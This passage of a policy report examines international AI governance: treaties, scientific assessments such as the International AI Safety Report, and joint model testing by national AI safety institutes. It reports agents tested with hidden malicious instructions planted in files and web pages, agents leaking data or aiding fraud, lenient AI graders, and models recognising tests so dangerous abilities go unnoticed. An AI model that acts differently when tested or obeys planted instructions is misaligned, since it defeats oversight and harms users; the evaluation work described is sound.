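The case could expose a gap in the Act, which exempts research, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks, but legal experts doubted that the Act extends that far. The Council of Europe's drafters anticipated this kind of problem and kept harmful testing within their convention's scope. The convention's wording is more useful here, but it lacks the Act's enforcement.

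Another weakness is the size of the Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few evaluators, the Office has to take much of what companies tell it on trust, however much access the law allows. The Office also has to promote the adoption of AI in Europe, which may make it slower to remove a popular model.

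### Depth and participation

An agreement's depth is how much it changes what its members would have done anyway. The OECD's Principles have many adherents but little depth, while the EU's rules have more depth but cover 27 member states. The Council of Europe convention shows how negotiators can give up depth to gain members. Its flexible treatment of companies made it easier for the United States to sign, but ratifying it might change little for an American developer as a result.

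A calculation with invented numbers helps show when the trade is worth making. Suppose ten companies build frontier models and pose equal risks. If every government joins a weak treaty that cuts each company's risk by 5%, total risk falls by 5%. A stricter treaty would cut each company's risk by 50%, but the countries that host eight of the companies refuse to join. The other two companies account for a fifth of the risk, so total risk falls by 10%, twice as much as under the weak treaty.

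If one of those two companies moves to a country outside the treaty, the strict treaty reduces total risk by 5%, the same as the weak one. If the second company leaves as well, the strict treaty achieves nothing. For frontier AI, a designer should therefore consider how many developers an agreement covers, and how easily they could leave, before considering how many countries have joined.

The EU partly gets around this problem by regulating anyone who supplies its market. Smaller countries that together have enough buyers could do the same without waiting for the US or China to sign an agreement. The approach works poorly for a model that a company uses only internally. Threatening to bar the model from the European market would not put pressure on the company, since it doesn't sell the model there, but the model could still attack a European hospital.

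A framework convention is another compromise, in which states first agree on general aims and a procedure, then add precise duties in later protocols, as they did on climate change. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, see a risk that such a convention on AI would stay too broad. They advise negotiators to list the protocols at the start, with a timetable, and to offer market access or a share of AI's benefits to states that join. Without a timetable, states can take credit for signing the general text and put off the protocols indefinitely.

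### Whether soft law hardens

Supporters of soft law often present it as a first step. Klein and Patrick, also covered in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and shared norms, which could prepare the way for binding ones. The record in AI gives this some support.

A board that produces only recommendations can still influence later legislation, particularly if its text is precise enough to copy. The clearest example is the definition of an "AI system" in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, both of which closely follow the OECD's wording. This saved their drafters from arguing over the definition and makes the two laws easier to use together.

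Shared duties are much less firmly established than shared vocabulary. The Hiroshima code is still voluntary three years after the G7 adopted it, and the reporting framework added publicity but no obligations. The Commission proposed the EU's binding rules, the AI Act, in April 2021, two and a half years before the code existed, so they are not evidence that the code worked. The EU could legislate because it already had a parliament, a court and an executive with power over companies, all of which the G7 lacks.

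In the EU, a voluntary code followed the binding law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet duties that the AI Act had already created. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Christoph, writing in May 2026, named Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed. Signatories can expect more trust and fewer questions from the Commission, which must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Companies have a reason to sign because the law will apply to them whether or not they do.

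Binding rules can also be weakened or delayed. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but the government revoked the order and later set up a voluntary scheme. The EU postponed the main date for its high-risk rules by 16 months. Soft law may still be the best choice for a new board that lacks support, but the board's designer should not assume it will get stronger over time. That would be more likely if the rules had a set date for review and a named body had the power to make them binding.

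### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Governments may refuse strict duties now because they think dangerous AI is far off, or because they do not want to slow their own companies for a danger that may never arrive. Scholefield and colleagues therefore propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which states would sign in advance. Its strict duties would begin only when particular conditions were met.

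Under the treaty, a developer that wanted to train a model above a set amount of computation would have to accept audits of the model, its information security and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. A finding that the risk is unacceptable would give the network authority to pause development. That would put the treaty at the top of the scale of legal power, above the AI Office, which can remove a model from the EU but cannot stop its training in another country.

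Governments can agree on a conditional treaty while disagreeing about the future. A minister who expects no serious danger gives up little by signing, because they expect the pause never to happen. One who expects danger soon gets a promise that would be much harder to negotiate in a crisis. Other proposals write several conditions into the same treaty. One by Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 operations, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25. The ban would start at two and a half times the level at which the EU begins its extra supervision, so it would take effect early.

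A treaty can define its conditions by computation, which is fairly easy to measure but becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. If, for example, developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that needed 10^25 operations at the start would need only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later and would fall well below an unchanged threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the threshold at least once a year, whereas Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to do so every couple of months. Diplomats are unlikely to reopen a treaty that often, so they would probably have to let a technical body change the threshold.

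The danger itself would be a better trigger, but it is much harder to establish. Righetti argues, in work the review covers, that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect. But a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. The treaty must therefore assign the burden of proof. If the institutes have to prove danger, a developer can keep training while they make their case. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that their models are safe, though they accept that nobody can yet do this by fully explaining how a model reaches its conclusions.

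The promise to pause will also be hardest to keep once a company reaches the threshold, because the country whose company gets there first will have the most to lose and may dispute the finding or leave the treaty. Negotiators can make both harder by settling in advance who decides whether the threshold has been reached, how quickly a pause begins and what a state loses by withdrawing. The auditing system would also have to be in place before any company reaches the threshold, so even a treaty with conditional duties needs some that apply from the first day.

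## Producing a shared scientific assessment

Governments that promise to act once AI becomes dangerous will have to agree on when that has happened, and governments that have made no such promise may want evidence before they act. Both need evidence from people whom rival governments will believe. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, calls shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though not a guarantee of it. "Precondition" may be too strong, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before scientists had firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to industrial chemicals.

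### How the climate panel works

Most proposals for an AI panel start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. It carries out no research. Its authors, who are volunteers, read what other scientists have published and judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion. A report goes through five stages:

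1. Governments set the scope. Experts draft an outline, chapter by chapter, and the member governments amend and approve it.
2. Scientists write the chapters. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the IPCC's elected officers choose among them, looking for a balance of specialisms and regions.
3. Outsiders review the drafts. Any expert may comment on the first draft, and governments join in on the second. The authors must respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 of them.
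4. Governments approve the summary for policymakers. Their delegates meet the authors, often for a week or more, and go through the text line by line. They work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence for hours.
5. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

Three working groups each produce a report this way, and a final report combines their findings. According to Pouget and colleagues, the whole process usually takes five to seven years. The last complete cycle ran from 2015 to 2023.

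Line-by-line approval gives the summary political force, because a delegation that has spent a week negotiating the wording cannot easily tell a later climate conference that the science is one-sided. Officials also learn the material, and many of them go on to negotiate treaties or write policy at home. Governments used the first IPCC report, published in 1990, in the talks that produced the UN climate convention two years later.

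Apart from the time it takes, the main drawback is that governments can hold out for weaker wording. The authors are in the room and can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters, so delegates can delete a finding or make it vaguer but cannot invent one. In Berlin in 2014, delegates deleted a summary's figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Pouget and colleagues also mention an accusation that the search for compromise has made IPCC predictions too optimistic. Governments would probably be more tempted to weaken findings about AI, where forecasts are less certain and a finding about one model could hurt a country's leading company.

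Governments have less control over some other UN assessments. On the biodiversity panel, IPBES, they set the scope and approve the summary, but usually in less detail. Authors can also draw on government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as scientific journals. On the UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, governments supply data and comment on drafts but approve nothing. Pouget and colleagues thought the UNSCEAR model would be a poor fit for AI because radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and it avoids the economic benefits of the technology.

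### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have much less say over the International AI Safety Report than over the IPCC's reports. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the backing of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, became its chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides most of the secretariat, alongside staff from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Montreal.

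A team of more than 30 writers produced the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior scientists, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also went to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

These nominees give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to use. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, and no government can remove text from it. A nominee who still disagrees can publish a dissent. Ireland's nominee did so over the interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative".

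The drawback of this independence is that no government has to endorse the findings. The 2026 edition includes a disclaimer to that effect, so a minister who dislikes a conclusion can ignore it without breaking a commitment. China nominated an adviser, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, did not, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report.

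The International AI Safety Report presents findings that policymakers could act on, but it does not recommend policies. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models also became more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI. Partly to avoid repeating the work of a new UN panel, it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

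### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call that autumn attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the 40 people the Secretary-General had proposed. No country may have more than two members; the United States and China have two each. Members serve three-year terms, but the UN describes the panel as a standing body.

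Members of the UN's AI panel serve as individuals, must disclose conflicts of interest, and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Neither governments nor UN officials approve their findings. The UN thus chose a model closer to its radiation committee than to the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues had advised it to use its greatest strength by bringing governments into the drafting.

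The Assembly also limited the panel to assessing existing research on non-military uses of AI and barred it from prescribing policy. The restriction to non-military uses is awkward because the same model can serve a hospital and an army. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left out autonomous weapons and treated the misuse of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate wherever the military is involved. A board that wanted to know how states might misuse AI would therefore need another source.

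The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 after three months of work, including a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also listed questions that scientists cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether productivity gains on single tasks will lead to gains across an economy, and how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. Governments and companies have adopted dozens of instruments for governing AI, but the panel found only limited evidence of how well they work in practice.

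Ho and colleagues doubted that a politically representative panel could agree on such unsettled science. The preliminary report is some evidence that it can, since 40 people from every region produced it quickly. But the members claimed only broad agreement, and none had to endorse every point. They have not yet shown that they can agree on a finding that would embarrass a powerful government.

Funding may be a more immediate weakness. The panel's secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. With so few donors, the panel would be in trouble if two of them stopped contributing.

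### The Global Dialogue

In the same resolution, the Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its annual report to governments. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

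UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the meeting four priorities, which IISD, a sustainable development think tank, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, who saw views converging in four areas. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: countries need the capacity to use AI well, not just access to it; closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment; human rights, especially children's, matter at every stage; and nobody can govern AI alone. The list leaves out safety testing and red lines. Few governments would object to what it includes, and none has to act on it.

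The meeting also led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this could strengthen countries' collective position but could not counter the technological dominance of the United States and China. American support looks unlikely because the United States came out against all multilateral AI governance the day before the UN Global Dialogue launched in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

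Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Geneva discussions on safe AI, have criticised the link between the Dialogue and the panel. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argue that scientists and diplomats are working on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel for the panel's evidence before the Dialogue meets again, in New York in May 2027, and a trust fund like the IPCC's to help poorer participants attend. The IPCC needs no such channel because its approval meetings put authors and officials in the same room for days. The UN avoided the delays of line-by-line approval but lost this contact between scientists and officials.

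### What each assessment can offer

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five to seven years a cycle | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with optional briefs |
| Who controls the text | Authors, but governments approve the summary | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Company data | Seldom essential | Companies comment on drafts and share what they choose | No power to demand it |
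| Political weight | High, because governments approve the wording | Moderate, and without American backing | Wide membership, but no government approves the findings |

Neither AI assessment has a good way to deal with its dependence on company data. Climate scientists can mostly rely on public measurements and peer-reviewed papers, but much of the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to the developers, including their own test results and records of how people use their models. The panel's preliminary report, for instance, cites Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos Preview. Letting companies comment on a draft helps remove mistakes, but the companies still decide which of their data the writers see.

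Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies, then combine and anonymise it before passing it to scientists. Governments could require companies to report, or protect those that report honestly from some legal consequences. AI safety institutes are obvious candidates for intermediaries because many already work with developers, while the EU's AI Office is a less obvious candidate because it can fine the companies it would ask for data.

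### One AI assessment or two

The two AI assessments already overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers on the 2026 Safety Report, also sit on the panel, and the panel's first report cites the Safety Report. Both assessments summarise existing research about once a year and do not recommend policy.

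Merging the Safety Report with the UN panel's report would save time for scarce specialists and for officials in small countries. It would also stop governments from picking whichever report suited them. The Safety Report would gain the legitimacy of a body that every UN member helped to create, and the panel would gain a secretariat with technical knowledge of frontier models. Even Pouget and colleagues, who want two reports, think a UN-led report would probably be the most viable if there could be only one.

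One proposal is to produce two separate assessments, on the view that no single process can be fast, technically deep and inclusive. The UN would work slowly with governments on a broad report about AI's risks and benefits, as the IPCC does on climate. Independent scientists outside the UN would produce a yearly report on advanced AI alone. If one organisation ran both, a dispute among governments could delay the scientists or put pressure on them to soften a finding.

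The UN's choice in 2025 weakened this argument. Its panel is also quick and independent, so the world now has two fast reports by scientists and no slow one that governments have approved. There are still two reasons to keep both. The panel's forty members have to cover everything from farming to child safety, so they cannot give loss of control as much attention as the Safety Report does. Keeping both also protects against the failure of either one, since Britain could stop funding the Safety Report's secretariat, and donors or the General Assembly could withdraw their support for the panel. But a second report is less useful as a second opinion while the same person leads both.

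It seems better to keep both the Safety Report and the UN panel but make them less alike. The report could remain quick and technical, while the panel could ask governments every few years to approve a short summary of what it considers settled. Pouget and colleagues propose connecting the two through a memorandum in which the UN would formally request the independent report each year, and letting them share some advisers and staff. They advise against tying the publication dates together. A good report can also inform the UN's work without formal ties. The UN drew widely on the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which Britain commissioned in the 2000s.

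The Safety Report would also need a permanent home. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

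The OECD has long produced yearly expert reports, but it works by consensus among its members and could hardly treat China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, has fewer political associations but less secure funding. A small group made these judgements in 2024. Britain was still the host in 2026, which suggests that none of the alternatives was compelling.

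### Keeping up with the models

Nine months after the first edition of the Safety Report, its chair and lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field. They cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields. The best AI systems answered about 5% correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by the time they wrote.

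An assessment can quickly go out of date. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the length doubles every *d* months, evidence that is *m* months old understates it by a factor of roughly 2^(*m*/*d*).

| Age of the evidence | If the length doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
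|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times too low | 1.7 times too low |
| 12 months | 3.3 times too low | 8 times too low |
| 6 years | Over 1,200 times too low | Over 260,000 times too low |

The bottom row shows that the IPCC's timetable would be far too slow to track what AI can do, though it isn't a forecast, because the trend may not last that long. A yearly report has a milder version of the same problem, since someone who reads it just before the next edition gets evidence more than a year old.

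Bengio's team responded with Key Updates, short reports published between the yearly editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks, and the second, in November, covered safeguards. The team also narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition and used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe several ways AI could develop by 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. Scenarios stay relevant longer than a description of the current best model, but they give ministers less to act on.

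The UN panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its suggested subjects for briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. A quick brief would help most on the abilities of frontier models, which change faster than these subjects.

Faster publication does not help when the evidence does not yet exist. Researchers need time to measure a model's effects on jobs or crime, and by then its developer may have replaced it. Both AI assessments describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early or respond too late if they wait for proof. A yearly report can still identify which risks are well established, which safeguards work and where experts disagree, because these findings often outlast any single model.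 But it cannot establish whether a model due for release next month is safe, which requires testing the model itself.

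## Testing AI models jointly

To find out whether a model is safe to release, a government has to test it first. This requires either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels access. Most AI safety institutes depend on cooperation, though the EU's AI Office has legal powers.

### How an institute tests a model

What testers can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. Through an ordinary online account they can question the model, but they see only what the company's filters let through. If they get a version without those filters and without the training that makes it refuse requests, they can see what the model could do for a criminal who got past those safeguards. With the weights, testers can also retrain the model or study its inner workings.

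The testers should then decide exactly what they want to measure, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the institutes' international network. For example, "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague, so they might ask "How many of these 40 hacking exercises can it solve alone?", though someone still has to show that the exercises resemble real attacks. Next, in a step called capability elicitation, the testers adjust prompts and settings until the model performs as well as they can make it. Otherwise, they may report that a model cannot do something that a more patient user could get it to do. After the run, they look for faulty tasks and check a sample of the automatic grading against human judgement.

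The institute usually sends its findings to the developer in private, so the company can fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. If the findings are bad, the institute can suggest better safeguards, a delay or a release to fewer customers, but the company decides. A government can still use other powers to intervene. Earlier in 2026, for example, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

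### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release.

The American institute has changed more. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and later renamed it again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including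 GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can test without permission because its weights are published. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards, which is less helpful for international cooperation.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre later renegotiated these agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

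The centre's resources are small for this workload. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

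The voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order is separate, and its tests are classified. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps design the tests, which identify models with cyber abilities advanced enough for the government to ask for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

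Voluntary access to models is fragile because another government can object to it. Stan reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For those weeks Britain could not test a leading model, even though it had money, expertise and willing companies.

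### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The new name drops "safety", and the network now concentrates on how to measure AI well.

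The network has no treaty and has announced no common budget. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates it, and each institute contributes its own staff to joint projects.

The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guide, mainly for independent testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they will next agree on further guidance, especially for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The first guide leaves out agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. A board would need to cover all of these before it could call a model dangerous.

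### The joint exercises

#### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that they chose easy, well-known tests to compare their methods. One test used school mathematics problems. Another checked reading comprehension and included questions that could not be answered from the text.

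| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed at first by more than five points. When the teams compared code and logs, they traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the software that picked out the final number. Singapore's apparent error rate for the same model fell from 10.1% to 3.8%.

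The reading scores differed because the Americans had worked harder on their instructions to the model and asked it to reason step by step. The two approaches measure different things, and neither is wrong. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80% on this test, only the American result among the three would have triggered it.

The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

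#### Safety across languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu. Pass rates in some categories reached about 99%, but these were tests of conversation, which a model can pass just by declining to answer.

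#### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The same nine members ran a third exercise, published in July 2025, on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the task was easy to handle carelessly.

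The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These figures reflect both safety and competence, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or misusing a tool. The Canadian team, which examined Farsi, found that agents often started harmful tasks but could not finish them. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

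Pass rates also differed widely between kinds of task, which the averages did not show. On leakage tasks in English, the larger model passed 84% of those with a planted instruction but only 34% of those in which the user asked for harm. Some passes were accidental, because the agent copied the malicious instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as a command.

Two other AI models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. They treated one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The French chapter gives the larger model's English pass rate as 60%, but the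 Canadian chapter gives 57%.

#### Agents that hack

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two openly released models on 79 fairly easy hacking puzzles and 40 professional-level ones, with ten attempts at each. In one set of baseline runs, the better model solved about 68% of the easier puzzles and 11% of the harder ones; the other solved 57% and 8%. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than anything else the teams varied. Letting a model process 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt instead of 2.5 million made almost no difference.

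The teams also found faults in the tests. One puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. These problems could make a model look safer than it is, although a more capable model might have worked around them.

Singapore and South Korea followed up in 2026 with a joint test of how agents leak data during routine work, using more realistic tasks.

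### What a common method must fix

Two laboratories can test the same model and count success differently. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. An institute that reports average success will give it 10%. One that asks whether the model can solve the puzzle at least once in ten attempts will report a chance of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The first figure matters to a customer who needs a reliable assistant, and the second to an attacker who can keep trying. The difference is large in practice. Seah and colleagues recorded both successes and failures on 49% of the easier puzzles for one model and 57% for the other.

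Small tests give less precise results. If the 156 agent tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% would have a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A treaty threshold therefore needs a rule for results close to it.

A common method has to fix the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts and how graders handle refusals and technical failures. Prompts are harder to standardise, and the NAAIMES guide recommends always scoring the same way but accepts that different models may need different prompts to show their best performance. Instead of fixing the prompts, laboratories could agree on a minimum effort, such as a number of expert hours and a list of tools to try, and publish what they did. The institutes in the pilot also discussed registering their plans before a test, which would make it harder to choose a convenient method afterwards.

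### Accepting another country's results

Under mutual recognition, states would accept each other's test results as their own. A developer could then go through one set of tests instead of ten, and small institutes could focus on the risks they know best.

A 1981 OECD Decision already requires members to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed OECD test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories. Some non-members, including India and Singapore, also take part. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. Under a similar AI agreement, Japan could accept British test results for a model without accepting Britain's view of how much risk is tolerable.

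AI institutes would first have to show that they are competent. They could periodically test the same open model without seeing one another's scores, then investigate any large differences. The 2024 pilot came close to this. A state would also need proof that the model on sale in its market is the one that another institute tested. Unlike a chemical, a model can change overnight if its developer updates it, so the agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test.

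Secrecy is more difficult because a developer could train its model on leaked test questions, and detailed questions about weapons could help a criminal. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute therefore recommends that evaluators disclose their purpose and method but withhold sensitive test data and ways to get round safeguards. A partner institute would then have to trust a score without seeing the questions. It could gain some confidence if the testing institute ran the secret test on several open models that both had already studied, and the models ranked as expected. This would not help much with America's classified tests unless Washington agreed to share the scores. Developers' agreements with institutes would also have to allow the institutes to share results abroad.

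Relying on one laboratory makes it more likely that a dangerous ability will be missed. If two institutes each miss such an ability one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only one time in 25. Under mutual recognition, only one institute runs the test, so the risk is one in five again. A sensible agreement would let any member repeat a test when it had doubts, and require a second test for the most dangerous abilities.

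Recognition of a partner's test results also has little effect where no law requires a test. Britain, for example, has no compulsory test that an American result could replace. Recognition can have more effect in the EU, where the AI Office could treat a partner's findings as evidence when it enforces the AI Act.

### Whether the network could become a board

One practical reason to build on the network is that its members have skilled staff who already work together, and a new organisation would take years to recruit them. The joint exercises have grown from three institutes testing models on school mathematics problems to nine institutes studying agents. The network also includes the United States and the EU, which between them have the most developers and the strongest regulator. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would give such a network authority to pause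 dangerous development.

The network has no such authority now, and its members have been moving away from it by narrowing the network's purpose to measurement. The American institute helped lead the pilot but is not on the published participant lists for the next two exercises. None of the exercises decided whether a company could release a model. China is not a member. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues rated the network as strong at withstanding political disputes. That rating looks optimistic after Washington's request in September 2026, which cut one founding member off from models that another was testing.

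In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, showing that such tests are possible. But they could do so only because Anthropic consented and two friendly governments both wanted the test.

The network therefore seems better suited to doing a board's technical work than to being the board itself. It could write the protocols, check that institutes are competent and carry out tests, while a body with legal power decided what to do about the results. Even a board like the one Canada has proposed, which would test models before release, would need a right of access that neither a company nor its home government could withdraw.

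## Setting standards and reviewing members as financial regulators do

Canada modelled its proposed board on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators around the world without a treaty or any power to fine. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no more legal authority than the FSB, but governments fear its lists of states with weak financial-crime controls enough to rewrite their laws. Both bodies agree on standards, check whether states apply them and publish what they find.

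### The Financial Stability Board

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, after failures at American and European banks had led to a worldwide recession. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. Since 2013 the FSB has been an association under Swiss law. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so its standards are not legally binding.

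The Financial Stability Board brings together national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions and groups of specialist regulators (Financial Stability Board, 2026). It consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. Each member jurisdiction has one to three seats. The United States, for example, sends its Treasury, central bank and securities regulator. The officials who agree to a standard are therefore often the ones who must write it into national rules.

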